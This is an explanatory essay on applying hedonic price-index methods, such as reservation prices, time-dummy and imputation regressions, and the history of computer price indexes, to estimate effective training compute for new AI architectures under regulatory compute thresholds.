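# Hedonic adjustment for new AI architectures in estimates of effective compute

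## Effective compute and the new-goods problem

Effective compute measures the computation used to train an AI model, adjusted for the quality of the training method. Two models trained with the same number of arithmetic operations can differ greatly in ability because one has a better design or better data. The better model's effective compute is the larger number of operations that a specified older method would have needed to reach the same result. The measure matters to regulators because some laws and proposals classify AI models by the computation used to make them. Economists who compile price indexes face a similar difficulty when they compare this year's computer with last year's, since the two are rarely the same machine. One of their tools is hedonic regression, which relates a product's price to characteristics such as speed and memory so that they can value changes in quality.

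### Counting training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. A language model consists of parameters, which are adjustable numbers, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the computer runs a forward pass, which produces a prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Union's Joint Research Centre, derive the standard rule from these two steps. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter and a backward pass about four, which makes six per parameter for every token:

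C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters in use and D the number of training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the same rule. In an annex, the Commission applies it to a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens and gets about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The rule ignores some operations that grow with the length of the text, but the error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the rule's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count, a difference of about 6%.

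### Why a fixed cap loosens

A training cap is a legal or treaty limit on the compute a developer may use to train one model. The EU's AI Act sets no cap, but it places extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which it presumes to have high-impact capabilities.

A threshold set in raw FLOP stays fixed while training methods improve. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fits a statistical model to past language models, the compute needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, a developer who trains at a 10²⁵ FLOP cap two years after its adoption gets a model that would have needed 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the cap was adopted. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) cites estimates of the yearly reduction that range from 3-fold to 60-fold. Over two years, these compound to 9-fold and 3,600-fold,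 so any particular figure deserves little weight. There is much less doubt that the compute needed is falling, and Barnett concludes that governments must lower the threshold if developers become able to train catastrophically dangerous models below it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper in favour of compute thresholds, likewise argues that new architectures and training techniques would soon make any fixed threshold out of date.

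Regulators need the correction when they aim to hold capability at or below some level, as with a cap. Erben and colleagues recommend that the EU use its threshold to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models at any time, which doesn't require the correction. For that purpose, they would raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP.

Effective compute supplies it. Epoch AI, a research group, gives the definition that many researchers use: training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency over an older method. The multiplier goes by the name of compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out how to find it:

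1. Train a model by the old method with compute C and record its performance.
2. Train a model with the improvement, again with compute C, and record the higher performance.
3. Estimate C′, the compute at which the old method would have reached that higher performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose a model built with a new method uses 10²⁴ FLOP to reach the performance that the old method would reach with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The compute-equivalent gain is 5, and the model's effective compute is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model would fall below a cap of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on raw compute but exceed the same cap on effective compute.

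OpenAI's GPT-3 and its much later gpt-oss-20b used the same amount of training compute, but the later model does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. From this comparison, Epoch AI calculates a gain of two to five times per year.

Step 3 is difficult because C′ is an estimate about a model that usually does not exist. The estimate also depends on the test. For InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions, Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain above 3,900 on instruction-following and no gain on many other language tests. The gain is also relative to a family of models, they note, since each family turns compute into capability at its own rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the gain as a function of compute, f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with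 compute C. If f rises with C, a single multiplier measured on small models will be wrong for large ones. The paper also shows that successive models can appear to improve exponentially against one baseline and not at all against another, so a figure for effective compute means little without a stated baseline.

The way compute is counted can also distort the figure. In distillation, a small model is trained on the outputs of a large one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early case that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. The European Commission lets providers exclude the teacher's compute, so part of what looks like efficiency is compute attributed to another model.

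### Models with no counterpart in the base period

The reference architecture is the model design against which researchers measure compute-equivalent gains, usually a dense transformer. A transformer is a neural network that uses a mechanism called attention to process each token in the context of the others around it. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token, and the six-operations rule fits this kind of model best. If every model in the base period is a dense transformer for text, three later kinds of model have features that no model of that period shares.

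A mixture-of-experts model routes each token through a few of its many sub-networks, so only some of its parameters are active at a time. It has two parameter counts, total and active, and Erben and colleagues use only the active count in the rule. In the base period the two counts are equal for every model, so data from that period provide no way to estimate the value of an inactive parameter.

A reasoning-trained model learns, largely by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards for good results), to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers. Part of its ability comes from test-time compute, the computation used when a model answers. No models in the base period were trained this way, and even for recent ones, Epoch AI finds too little public data on compute used after the initial training to work out a trend.

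A multimodal model handles images, sound or video as well as text. Text models have no scores on image tasks, so a multimodal model's image scores can't be matched to theirs. The counting rule may also fail, because many image networks reuse the same parameters across a picture and their compute depends on the picture's size. The European Commission estimated compute from the hardware for an image generator with one billion parameters, multiplying 200,000 GPU-hours by the chips' peak speed and an assumed 50% utilisation to get about 10²³ FLOP.

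### Price indexes and the new-goods problem

A price index expresses the cost of a set of goods as a percentage of its cost in a base period. The aim is to track what the US Bureau of Labor Statistics calls "pure" price change, meaning change that does not come from a difference in quality. The simplest method is a matched-model index, which compares only products sold in both periods. If an unchanged laptop costs 5% less than last year, the entire drop is pure price change.

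The method does not work for a product that was not on sale in the earlier period. *Estimating the Benefits of New Products* (Diewert and Feenstra, 2022) describes this new-goods problem as one of the more pressing problems facing statistical agencies. In an invented market, for example, a hundred people buy a computer each period, and at first they all buy desktops. In period 1 a laptop goes on sale at the same price, and ten of them prefer it.

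| | Period 0 | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a desktop | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Price of a laptop | not on sale | $1,000 | $900 |
| Desktops and laptops sold | 100 and 0 | 90 and 10 | 90 and 10 |
| Matched-model index | 100 | 100 | 99 |

The index stays at 100 between periods 0 and 1 because the desktop is the only product sold in both, and its price has not changed. Ten buyers are better off, since they chose the laptop when they could have bought the desktop at the old price, but the index never includes this gain. When the laptop's price later drops by $100, the index falls by 1%, because the laptop accounts for a tenth of spending and is now 10% cheaper.

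The British economist John Hicks proposed the classical solution in 1940. He would fill the empty cell with the reservation price, the price at which demand for the new good would have been zero in the earlier period, and then calculate the index as usual. Suppose that demand for the laptop falls in a straight line as its price rises and reaches zero at $1,200. The ten buyers would then have been willing to pay an average of $100 more than they did, a gain of $1,000, or 1% of all spending. With $1,200 in the empty cell, the period 1 basket cost $102,000 at period 0 prices and costs $100,000 now, which gives an index of 98. The period 0 basket, which was all desktops, gives an index of 100. The geometric mean of the two, known as the Fisher index, is 99, a fall of 1% that matches the buyers' gain.

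Estimating the $1,200 is the hard part. Hausman (1996), in *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition*, estimated such a price for Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, a cereal General Mills introduced in 1989. He used sales and prices from several cities to estimate how demand for each brand responds to its own price and its rivals' prices, then extended the demand curve to the price at which sales fall to zero. His best estimate was $7.14, with a standard error of $1.33, against an actual average price of about $3.50. The implied gain to American consumers was $78.1 million a year, or about 31 cents per person. New brands made up about a quarter of cereal consumption over ten years. Hausman estimated that if all of them resembled this one, the official price index for cereal was about 25% too high, or about 20% after accounting for the higher prices a new brand lets its maker charge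 for its old ones.

That is a surprisingly large gain for one new kind of Cheerios, and much of it depends on a part of the demand curve that nobody has observed, since no shop in the data charged anything close to $7. When Hausman extended the observed part of the curve with a straight line, the reservation price fell to between $5.55 and $5.94. When he used another common demand model, the reservation price became infinite and the consumers' gain roughly tripled. Timothy Bresnahan, in a comment printed with Hausman's chapter, objected that the method assumes there are no nationwide shifts in demand from one brand to another, such as those caused by a successful advertising campaign. If such shifts occur, the estimated demand curve is too steep and the estimated gain too large. The choice of model has remained a problem. Diewert and Feenstra fitted two demand systems to the same frozen-juice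 sales from a single grocery store, and the estimated gains from new products were about six times as large with one as with the other.

Estimates of effective compute can also have a missing value. For a mixture-of-experts model, it is C′, the compute a dense transformer would have needed to perform as well. If no dense model has performed that well, researchers have to estimate C′ by extending a curve beyond its last data point, much as Hausman extended his demand curve. A laboratory with enough money can sometimes check the estimate by training the dense model, whereas no one can go back and sell Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios in 1988. C′ also differs from a reservation price in that it depends only on the operations needed to reach a given result, not on buyers' demand.

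### The hedonic alternative

Hedonic regression avoids estimating a demand curve by treating a product as a bundle of characteristics. In the basic form that the Bureau of Labor Statistics describes for rented cloud computers, the regression estimates how much memory, storage, processor performance and other characteristics each add to the logarithm of the price. These estimates give a base-period price for a machine that did not exist then, provided that older machines had the same characteristics in some amount. Statistical agencies have used such adjustments for computers for years. The US consumer price index for computers and related goods fell by about three-quarters between 2005 and 2018. The economics blog Conversable Economist explains that this figure refers to the price of a machine with 2005 characteristics, not to what shoppers paid.

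Hausman questioned the hedonic approach because he could not see how to describe Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios by its attributes, short of measuring the apples and the cinnamon. Bresnahan pointed out that hedonic studies implicitly treat a new good as a perfect substitute for some quantity of the old ones. A faster processor fits that assumption fairly well, but a model that processes images or reasons at length before answering may not. A hedonic regression could in principle estimate C′ for a new architecture, with training compute in place of price and a model's capability and design features in place of memory and storage. It is unclear whether such a regression can put mixture-of-experts, reasoning-trained and multimodal models on one scale with dense text models accurately enough for a training cap to depend on the result.

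## What a hedonic regression for compute would estimate

A hedonic regression estimates a function h(z), the expected price of a product with characteristics z. Andrew Court published such a regression for cars in 1939, but for decades economists had no agreed interpretation of the coefficients. Their meaning depends partly on the behavior of buyers and sellers. This matters for effective compute because no market attaches a FLOP count to each level of capability.

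### What the coefficients mean

The standard theory comes from Rosen's *Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets* (1974). Each buyer has a value function, the most they would pay for each bundle of characteristics at a given level of well-being. Each seller has an offer function, the least they would accept for each bundle at a given profit. Buyers and sellers trade where the two functions touch, and observed prices are the prices at these points.

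Suppose a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory sells for $800 and an otherwise identical one with 16 gigabytes sells for $900. A regression would estimate the price of the extra memory at $100. People who bought the larger laptop value the extra memory at $100 or more, and people who bought the smaller one value it at $100 or less. The firms that make the larger laptop can add the memory for $100 or less. So the coefficient is neither the average buyer's valuation nor the average firm's cost, and Rosen showed that prices and characteristics alone generally do not reveal either. However, the price schedule does trace sellers' costs if all sellers have the same costs, and buyers' valuations if all buyers have the same tastes and incomes.

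Rosen assumed perfect competition. Pakes (2003), in *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indexes with an Application to PC's*, allows for firms with some power over price, which gives

h(z) = expected marginal cost given z + expected mark-up given z

Mark-ups depend on what else is for sale. A new fast chip lowers the mark-up on the computers that used to be the fastest, so the coefficient on speed can change even though those computers haven't. In Pakes's data for 1995 to 1999, the linear term for processor speed was positive in some years and negative in others. But the price index hardly depended on the details of the regression, and estimates of its average yearly fall ranged from 15.6% to 17.6%. Expensive machines tended to be better in every respect, so the regression could predict their prices well without separating the value of speed from that of memory.

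Since a price reflects both value and cost, statisticians had to decide which one a quality adjustment should measure. Jack Triplett, who wrote the OECD's *Handbook on Hedonic Indexes and Quality Adjustments in Price Indexes*, argued that an index of what consumers pay should use the value to the user, and an index of what producers receive should use the resource cost. *Item Substitution, Sample Space, and New Goods*, a chapter of the IMF's international manual on producer prices, gives the example of a firm that puts a stronger and more flexible coating on its electrical cable. The new coating adds little to the cost, but the cable sells for much more. A producer price index deducts only the small extra cost from the price difference and treats the rest as a price increase.

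Effective compute, which does not depend on what anyone would pay, is a resource-cost measure.

### What a hedonic index bounds

Pakes also related the hedonic price index to consumers' welfare. Suppose someone paid $1,500 for a computer in period 0, and the hedonic function for period 1 gives a price of $1,200 for the same machine. If her income falls by $300, she can still buy the same computer and have as much left for everything else. She may also find a new machine she prefers, so she is at least as well off as before. The true cost of living has therefore fallen by $300 or more, and the hedonic index gives an upper bound on the price change.

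The argument assumes only that people prefer more money to less and that the old machine is still available. If shops have withdrawn it, the bound can still hold if they sell another machine that every buyer considers at least as good. However, the bound may be loose. Pakes notes that a hedonic index leaves out the gain to people who valued a laptop's portability at more than its extra price. The matched-model index in the earlier example of desktops and laptops leaves out the same gain.

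Effective compute has no equivalent bound. Pakes's proof depends on a consumer who can keep her old choice and will change it only for something better, and she has no counterpart in the relation between compute and capability. An estimated compute-equivalent gain can be too high or too low, so a regulator can't assume that any error is in the safe direction.

### Three ways to build the index

The time-dummy method fits one regression to the products of both periods, with an indicator T that equals 1 in the later period and 0 in the earlier one:

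ln p = a + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + … + dT + error

The index for the later period is 100 × eᵈ. The method is simple and makes good use of small samples, but it assumes that each characteristic adds the same percentage to the price in both periods. Pakes tested that assumption on the computer data and rejected it in almost every form.

The characteristics-price method fits a separate function for each period and uses both to price one fixed bundle, z̄, usually the average product:

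I = 100 × h₁(z̄) / h₀(z̄)

Suppose a computer costs $400 plus $50 per gigabyte of memory in period 0, and $300 plus $30 per gigabyte in period 1. An 8-gigabyte machine falls from $800 to $540, for an index of 67.5. A 16-gigabyte machine falls from $1,200 to $780, for an index of 65. The index depends slightly on the choice of bundle, which the time-dummy method would not show because it gives a single percentage for all machines.

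The imputation method works product by product. For every product i sold in period 0, with price pᵢ and quantity qᵢ, the period 1 function supplies a predicted price:

I = 100 × Σ qᵢh₁(zᵢ) / Σ qᵢpᵢ

A statistician can also use the period 0 function to estimate what period 1's products would have cost in period 0. Bajari, Cen and colleagues (2021), in *Hedonic Prices and Quality Adjusted Price Indices Powered by AI*, combine the two methods in a Fisher index for clothing sold by Amazon. They treat hedonic modelling as a prediction problem. Neural networks turn each product's description and photographs into numerical characteristics, and the resulting models account for 80% to 90% of the variation in prices not used to train them.

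For a new AI architecture, the imputation back in time is the one that matters, because it would give C′, the compute the reference method would have needed.

### Compute as the price, or capability as the output

There are two ways to put training compute into a regression of this kind. Let S be a model's capability score, one number estimated from its results on one or more benchmarks. Let A equal 1 for a model with the new architecture and 0 for a dense model. The compute regression puts training compute where the price would be:

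log₁₀ C = a + bS + gA + error

If g is −0.5, models with the new architecture used about a third as much compute as dense models with the same score (10⁻⁰·⁵ ≈ 0.32), which implies a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.2. The closest existing study, Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), regresses the posted dollar prices of AI services, rather than compute, on a capability score. Firms set those prices in competition, so Rosen's and Pakes's interpretations apply, and Zhu relies on both. Training compute is different because a developer chooses the amount before anyone knows how capable the model will be.

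The capability regression turns the equation around:

S = a + β log₁₀ C + δA + error

This equation is closer to what economists call a production function, which relates a firm's output to its inputs. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) fit an equation of this type. Their output is a transformed score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, and they include indicators for release period and developer instead of one for architecture.

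A capability score may combine mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and whoever constructs the score decides how much each one counts. In a regression of computer prices on characteristics, by contrast, buyers and sellers have already settled how much a gigabyte of memory is worth relative to a faster processor. The choice of weights affects the estimate of progress, because measured progress differs between tests. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared algorithmic progress multiplied effective compute by 7.5 over their sample period on MMLU-Pro and by 11 on a mathematics test.

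The estimate also depends on how the performance scale is spaced. In percentage points, an improvement from 50% to 60% on a test is twice as large as one from 90% to 95%. Mertens and colleagues use log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)), where y is the share of correct answers after a correction for guessing. On that scale, the first improvement is 0.41 and the second is 0.75. Both scales rank models identically, but they can give quite different values for an architecture's advantage. Zhu makes the same point about price indexes, that agreement on which model is better does not establish how much better it is.

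### From a coefficient to a compute-equivalent gain

The capability regression yields a compute-equivalent gain in a few steps. A model with the new architecture and compute C has an expected score of a + β log₁₀ C + δ. A dense model with compute C′ has an expected score of a + β log₁₀ C′. The gain is the ratio C′/C at which the two scores are equal:

β log₁₀ C′ = β log₁₀ C + δ

log₁₀(C′/C) = δ/β

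C′/C = 10^(δ/β)

Mertens and colleagues derive the same expression for the effect of a release period, and it also applies to an architecture. Suppose β = 0.8, so ten times as much compute raises the score by 0.8, and δ = 0.6. Then δ/β is 0.75 and the gain is 10⁰·⁷⁵, or about 5.6. A model with this architecture trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP has an effective compute of about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Multiplying every score by ten makes δ and β ten times larger and leaves the gain unchanged. But the result depends on the assumption that compute helps both kinds of model equally. Suppose the new architecture's advantage is 0.6 at 10²⁴ FLOP, and its slope is 0.9 per tenfold increase in compute, compared with 0.8 for the dense architecture. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the advantage is 0.8 and the gain is 10 instead of 5.6. Gundlach and colleagues describe this problem when they treat the gain as a function of compute.

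### Reversing the regression

The compute regression generally gives a different gain from the capability regression, even though both use the same data, and the difference can be large.

Keep β = 0.8 and δ = 0.6, and suppose that dense and new models used the same amount of compute on average (on the logarithmic scale). Suppose also that compute accounts for half the variation in scores within each group, so the within-group R² is 0.5. The slope b in the compute regression is then R²/β, or 0.625. The new models score 0.6 higher on average with the same average compute, so

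g = 0 − 0.625 × 0.6 = −0.375

The implied gain is 10⁰·³⁷⁵, or about 2.4, so the model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP has an effective compute of about 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model would comply with a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute, whereas the capability regression would put it over the limit.

The gap arises because the two regressions compare different models. The compute regression estimates how much compute was used by dense models that reached a given high score. Many of them reached it partly through unusually good data or engineering, so they used less compute than a typical dense model would have needed. The capability regression estimates what a typical dense model achieves with a given amount of compute, which is closer to the definition of C′.

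That favours the capability regression if the scatter comes from real differences between models, but some of it may come from errors in the compute figures. For several large proprietary models, Mertens and colleagues had to use outside estimates that they consider very uncertain. Random errors in compute flatten the estimated slope β, which makes 10^(δ/β) too large. If all of the scatter came from such errors, the compute regression would be the right one. If average compute is equal and the errors in compute and score are unrelated, the true gain lies between the two estimates.

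The bias gets worse when the new models are also larger. If they use ten times as much compute on average as the old ones and everything else stays the same, their average score is 1.4 higher. The coefficient g is then 1 − 0.625 × 1.4, or 0.125, so the compute regression makes the new architecture look less efficient than the old one.

| Estimated gain | Equal average compute | New models use ten times as much |
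|---|---|---|
| Capability regression | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Compute regression | 2.4 | 0.75 |

### When the data cannot separate the effects

Both regressions need some new models without the new feature, or some old models with it. Add a period indicator T to the capability regression:

S = a + β log₁₀ C + δA + τT + error

Here τ measures general progress, such as better data, that raises the scores of all later models. If every later model has the new architecture and no earlier model does, A and T are the same variable, so the regression can estimate only the sum of δ and τ, not how it divides between them. Suppose the sum is 0.9 and β is 0.8. If architecture accounts for all of the sum, the gain from architecture is about 13. If architecture accounts for 0.2 and general progress for 0.7, the gain from architecture is about 1.8.

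A regulator may not need to separate the new architecture's effect from general progress. If the aim is to compare later models with the base period, the combined figure of 13 is the relevant one. The regulator does need to separate the two once a developer trains a new dense model, which benefits from the general progress but lacks the new architecture.

A few late dense models would in principle make the two effects separable, but those models may be unusual. Pakes points out that the computers withdrawn from sale are disproportionately those that newer products have made obsolete, so those still on sale are a biased sample. If leading laboratories switch to a new architecture first, the remaining dense models will come from weaker developers, and δ will include the difference in skill. Developer indicators correct for this only where the same developer trains both kinds of model.

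A related problem is that the regression cannot estimate the effect of a characteristic that did not vary in the base period. Pakes had this problem when using the base-period regression to price later computers. The most detailed version included the type of chip, but some later chips did not exist in the base period, so Pakes used a simpler version. Inactive parameters in a mixture-of-experts model raise the same problem.

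Pakes suggests a simple check for overlap, the range of characteristics found in both old and new products. For each characteristic j of a product, the value should satisfy

minimum of zⱼ in the other period ≤ zⱼ ≤ maximum of zⱼ in the other period

In the computer data, including machines that failed this check made little difference to the index. The check is much harder to pass for AI architectures. If all base-period models are dense, the indicator A is 0 for all of them, so every model with the new architecture fails. The check can also be too lenient, because it tests each characteristic separately. A computer with the fastest processor and the smallest memory of the base period would pass even if nobody had ever sold a similar machine.

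The imputation method avoids estimating δ. A researcher fits the capability regression to dense models alone and finds the compute at which the fitted line reaches the new model's score:

log₁₀ C′ = (S − a)/β

Overlap now means that dense models have reached the new model's score. If they have, the researcher can interpolate. If none has, the researcher must extend the fitted line, and a wrong slope produces a larger error the further the line is extended. This version estimates effective compute separately for each new model, and the estimate includes whatever the developer gained from good data or lost through mistakes.

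Pakes could tolerate unstable coefficients because the index needed only accurate price predictions. The imputation method shares some of that advantage. The formula 10^(δ/β) does not, because it uses two individual coefficients, and errors in either one affect the result.

### More of the same, or something new

Price statisticians distinguish between evolutionary and revolutionary new goods, a distinction the IMF chapter takes from work by Merkel in 2000. An evolutionary good extends an existing one and is typically made on the same production line or with similar inputs, so statisticians can in principle adjust for the difference in quality. A revolutionary good differs substantially from anything before it and usually comes from a new production process. Merkel considered it "virtually impossible" to adjust for quality between such a good and an older one. The chapter likewise limits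 hedonic estimates to goods that combine existing characteristics in a new way.

A car with a bigger engine is easy to classify as an improved product, since older cars had engines of various sizes. The IMF's *Temporarily and Permanently Missing Prices and Quality Change*, a draft chapter for the consumer price manual, gives the zip fastener, which replaced buttons on clothing, as an example of a really new item. Many products are harder to classify. The National Research Council's *At What Price?* (2002) discusses whether a mobile phone is an improved wired phone or an entirely new product, and concludes that the line is "inevitably arbitrary".

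Statisticians also handle the two kinds of goods differently in practice. An evolutionary good can replace an old item in the index after a quality adjustment. A revolutionary good is added as a separate item once statisticians have its prices for two periods. The index follows its price from then on, but never includes the gain from its arrival. The equivalent for effective compute would be to give the new kind of model its own reference architecture. That would track later improvements within the new kind, but would not show how the first such model compares with the dense models before it.

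Whether an AI model is evolutionary depends partly on how a researcher describes it. A mixture-of-experts model has a routing mechanism that no dense model has, so it counts as new in a regression on design features. If the researcher describes models only by compute and a text-based capability score, the same model is a new combination of familiar quantities, and a dense model could in principle match its score. Many developers also train mixture-of-experts models on similar chips and text, which fits Merkel's definition of an evolutionary good. Image interpretation is harder to treat this way, because no amount of extra compute would give a text model an image score.

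## Computers and microprocessors in official price statistics

Economists have applied hedonic regression to computers since the 1960s, and US statistical agencies have done so since the 1980s. Computers improved unusually fast and their makers changed the basic design more than once, so they are the nearest precedent for measuring new AI architectures on a scale built for older ones.

### Mainframes and personal computers

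In 1967 the economist Gregory Chow related the rental prices of mainframe computers to their multiplication speed, memory size and access time. According to Holdway's overview from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), *Quality-Adjusting Computer Prices in the Producer Price Index*, Chow found that quality-adjusted prices fell by 21% a year from 1960 to 1965. Two later studies of mainframes covering longer periods found declines of 22% and 27% a year. Holdway considers the results remarkably similar, given how many choices the researchers had to make about data, equations and characteristics.

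In the mid-1980s the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, adopted hedonic price indexes for computers that it had developed with IBM. The indexes adjusted for quality mainly by using a processor's speed and memory capacity, and a disk drive's storage capacity and speed. *Sources of Price Decline in Computer Processors* similarly describes performance as the speed at which a processor executes instructions and the capacity of its main memory. A matched-model index can miss much of the progress in computers because makers do not always cut an old model's price when a better one comes out. A hedonic index includes the improvement as soon as the new model goes on sale.

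Personal computers got cheaper even faster. Berndt, Griliches and Rappaport, in *Econometric Estimates of Price Indexes for Personal Computers in the 1990s*, found that quality-adjusted prices fell by about 32% a year for desktops and 24% for mobile computers. The coefficients on the characteristics differed between the two types, so a single equation would not have suited both.

BLS took up the problem in 1987. *An experimental price index for the computer industry* (Sinclair and Catron, 1990) describes a pilot study that tested several methods of quality adjustment on computers and peripheral equipment. BLS later used hedonic regressions in its producer price index, but only to value particular changes in a machine. The index still followed the prices that firms reported, as Holdway explains. Suppose a firm replaces a $1,000 computer with one that has more memory and costs $1,020, and the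 regression values the extra memory at $60. BLS would subtract $60 from the new price and record a 4% fall, from $1,000 to $960.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) used hedonic regressions for personal computers in the consumer price index from January 1998 to September 2003. BLS regarded the effort as successful, but it never applied the regressions' estimates for chip speed because it considered them unreliable. It stopped using the regressions because the components of a personal computer changed so quickly. BLS re-estimated its hedonic models for consumer goods only about every two years. It replaced the regressions with attribute cost adjustment, in which staff look up the price of each component sold separately. By 2008 they had a database of 250 to 300 component prices, which they updated monthly.

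BLS still adjusts computer prices this way, with separate categories for the processor, memory, hard drive, video card and monitor. The method needs a market price for every part, and it shows no improvement when a faster chip costs the same as the one it replaces. It would be little help with AI architectures, since nobody sells a mixture-of-experts model's routing mechanism separately. BLS no longer uses hedonic regression for computers, but it still does for other consumer goods, including clothing, appliances and smartphones.

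### The end of clock speed as a measure of quality

A microprocessor is the chip that carries out a computer's instructions. For years, people usually judged it by its clock speed, measured in millions or billions of cycles per second. This measure had problems even in the 1990s. Holdway (2001), in *An Alternative Methodology*, gives the example of the Celeron, which Intel introduced in 1998 by removing the L2 cache, a block of fast memory, from its Pentium II. The Celeron ran at 266 megahertz, but reviewers found it slower than an older 233-megahertz chip. On Intel's own benchmark, it scored 30% below a Pentium II with the same clock speed.

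Holdway distinguishes three ways manufacturers change chips: shrinking the circuits without altering the design, adding features to an existing design, and redesigning the core logic. Intel redesigned the core logic for the Pentium II, which could execute up to four instructions per cycle, compared with two for the original Pentium, so the two chips' clock speeds were not directly comparable.

Production cost, the usual basis for quality adjustment in producer price indexes, was no better a guide. Holdway cites estimates that a Pentium cost $111 to make when it first appeared and $40 two or three years later, while its top speed rose from 66 to 200 megahertz. Taken literally, the extra cost of the better chip was negative. The right comparison would be with the cost of making the faster chip using the old technology, but nobody had that figure. Holdway credits Jack Triplett with the general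 point that statisticians may know what the old machine cost under the old technology and what the new machine cost under the new one, but not what both cost under the same technology. The missing figure corresponds to C′ in an estimate of effective compute.

Clock speed became a much less useful measure of chip performance after 2004. Faster chips were producing too much heat, so Intel stopped raising clock speed and from 2005 put several processing cores on each chip, while also improving the design of the cores. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, tracked performance with benchmark scores from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit that sets standard tests for computing equipment. Average scores for new desktop chips rose about 41% a year from 2000 to 2004, and about 29% a year from 2004 to 2013, when clock speed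 had stalled.

### A benchmark in place of specifications

Intel cut the list prices of all the desktop chips it introduced in 2000 and 2001 within four quarters of their introduction, but it did this for only about 20% of those introduced from 2010 to 2012. The official producer price index was a matched-model index, so it recorded little change even when Intel introduced better chips at lower prices. Byrne and colleagues could not tell whether buyers paid the unchanged list prices or received unpublished discounts.

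They proposed a hedonic index that measures quality only by a chip's SPEC score. For each pair of adjacent years, they fitted a time-dummy regression of the logarithm of a chip's price on the logarithm of its score. The score combines 12 tasks that rely on whole-number arithmetic, such as word processing, with 17 that rely on decimal arithmetic, such as speech recognition. Their preferred version uses only a chip's first four quarterly prices, to limit the effect of hidden discounts and of old chips that few people still bought. In 1986, the IBM economists had gone further and recommended using only each mainframe's price at introduction.

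The sample contained 177 Intel desktop chips. SPEC had no published scores for almost half of the chips Intel introduced, and the ones with scores tended to be more expensive. Byrne and colleagues checked for bias by building a matched-model index for each group, and the two indexes followed a similar path. SPEC replaced its tests in 2006. Since each regression covered only two years, the researchers could use the old tests up to 2006 and the new ones afterwards, then link the yearly changes without comparing old scores with new ones.

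For comparison, they ran the same regressions with seven specifications in place of the score, including clock speed, number of cores and cache memory. The table gives average price changes per year.

| Index | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonic, SPEC score, early prices | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Hedonic, SPEC score, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Hedonic, specifications, early prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |
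| Official producer price index | −48% | −26% | −6% |

Using a benchmark instead of specifications in the regression made little difference before the change in design, but a large difference afterwards. A chip of a given quality that cost $100 in 2009 would have cost about $11 in 2013 according to the preferred index, $55 according to the index based on specifications and $78 according to the official index.

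The specification regressions implied that chip quality did not improve from 2010 to 2013. Byrne and colleagues found this implausible because it would mean either that the industry's standard benchmark was badly wrong or that buyers valued performance very little. The regressions included the number of cores but had no variable for how well each core performed. Implied quality closely followed clock speed, even though clock speed was only one of seven characteristics.

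However, the specifications predicted prices better, accounting for about 70% of the variation, compared with about 45% for the SPEC score. A regression can explain well why some chips cost more than others in a given year and still miss an improvement that all the new chips share.

### What BLS tested and adopted

BLS economists rebuilt Byrne and colleagues' dataset for 2009 to 2013 and got nearly the same result with the same method, a price fall of 45% a year. The result changed a lot when they altered the regression. Byrne and colleagues had used SPEC's "speed" score, which measures performance on single tasks. SPEC also publishes a "rate" score for many tasks at once.

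| Chip | Cores | SPEC speed | SPEC rate | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i3-6100 | 2 | 73 | 132 | $117 |
| i7-4790K | 4 | 71 | 183 | $339 |
| i7-5960X | 8 | 72 | 328 | $999 |

The speed score doesn't account for the third chip costing more than eight times as much as the first. With the rate score instead, the estimated price fall was 30% a year. By contrast, Byrne and colleagues had reported very similar results with either score. When BLS used both scores and seven specifications together, the fall was 9% a year and the regression accounted for 96% of the variation in prices, up from 65%. BLS then tried all 512 combinations of the nine variables. The average fall was 14%, and the regression with the speed score alone gave the largest fall.

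Part of the reason is that that regression gives the score so much weight. In Byrne and colleagues' regressions for 2009 to 2012, the coefficient on performance was about 2.6. Since price and performance are both in logarithms, a chip with a 20% higher score was predicted to cost about 60% more (1.2²·⁶ ≈ 1.6). The index therefore counted a 20% improvement from one year to the next as a 60% improvement in quality. If the most expensive chips also had more cores, which the speed score largely does not measure, some of that 60% was the price of the extra cores.

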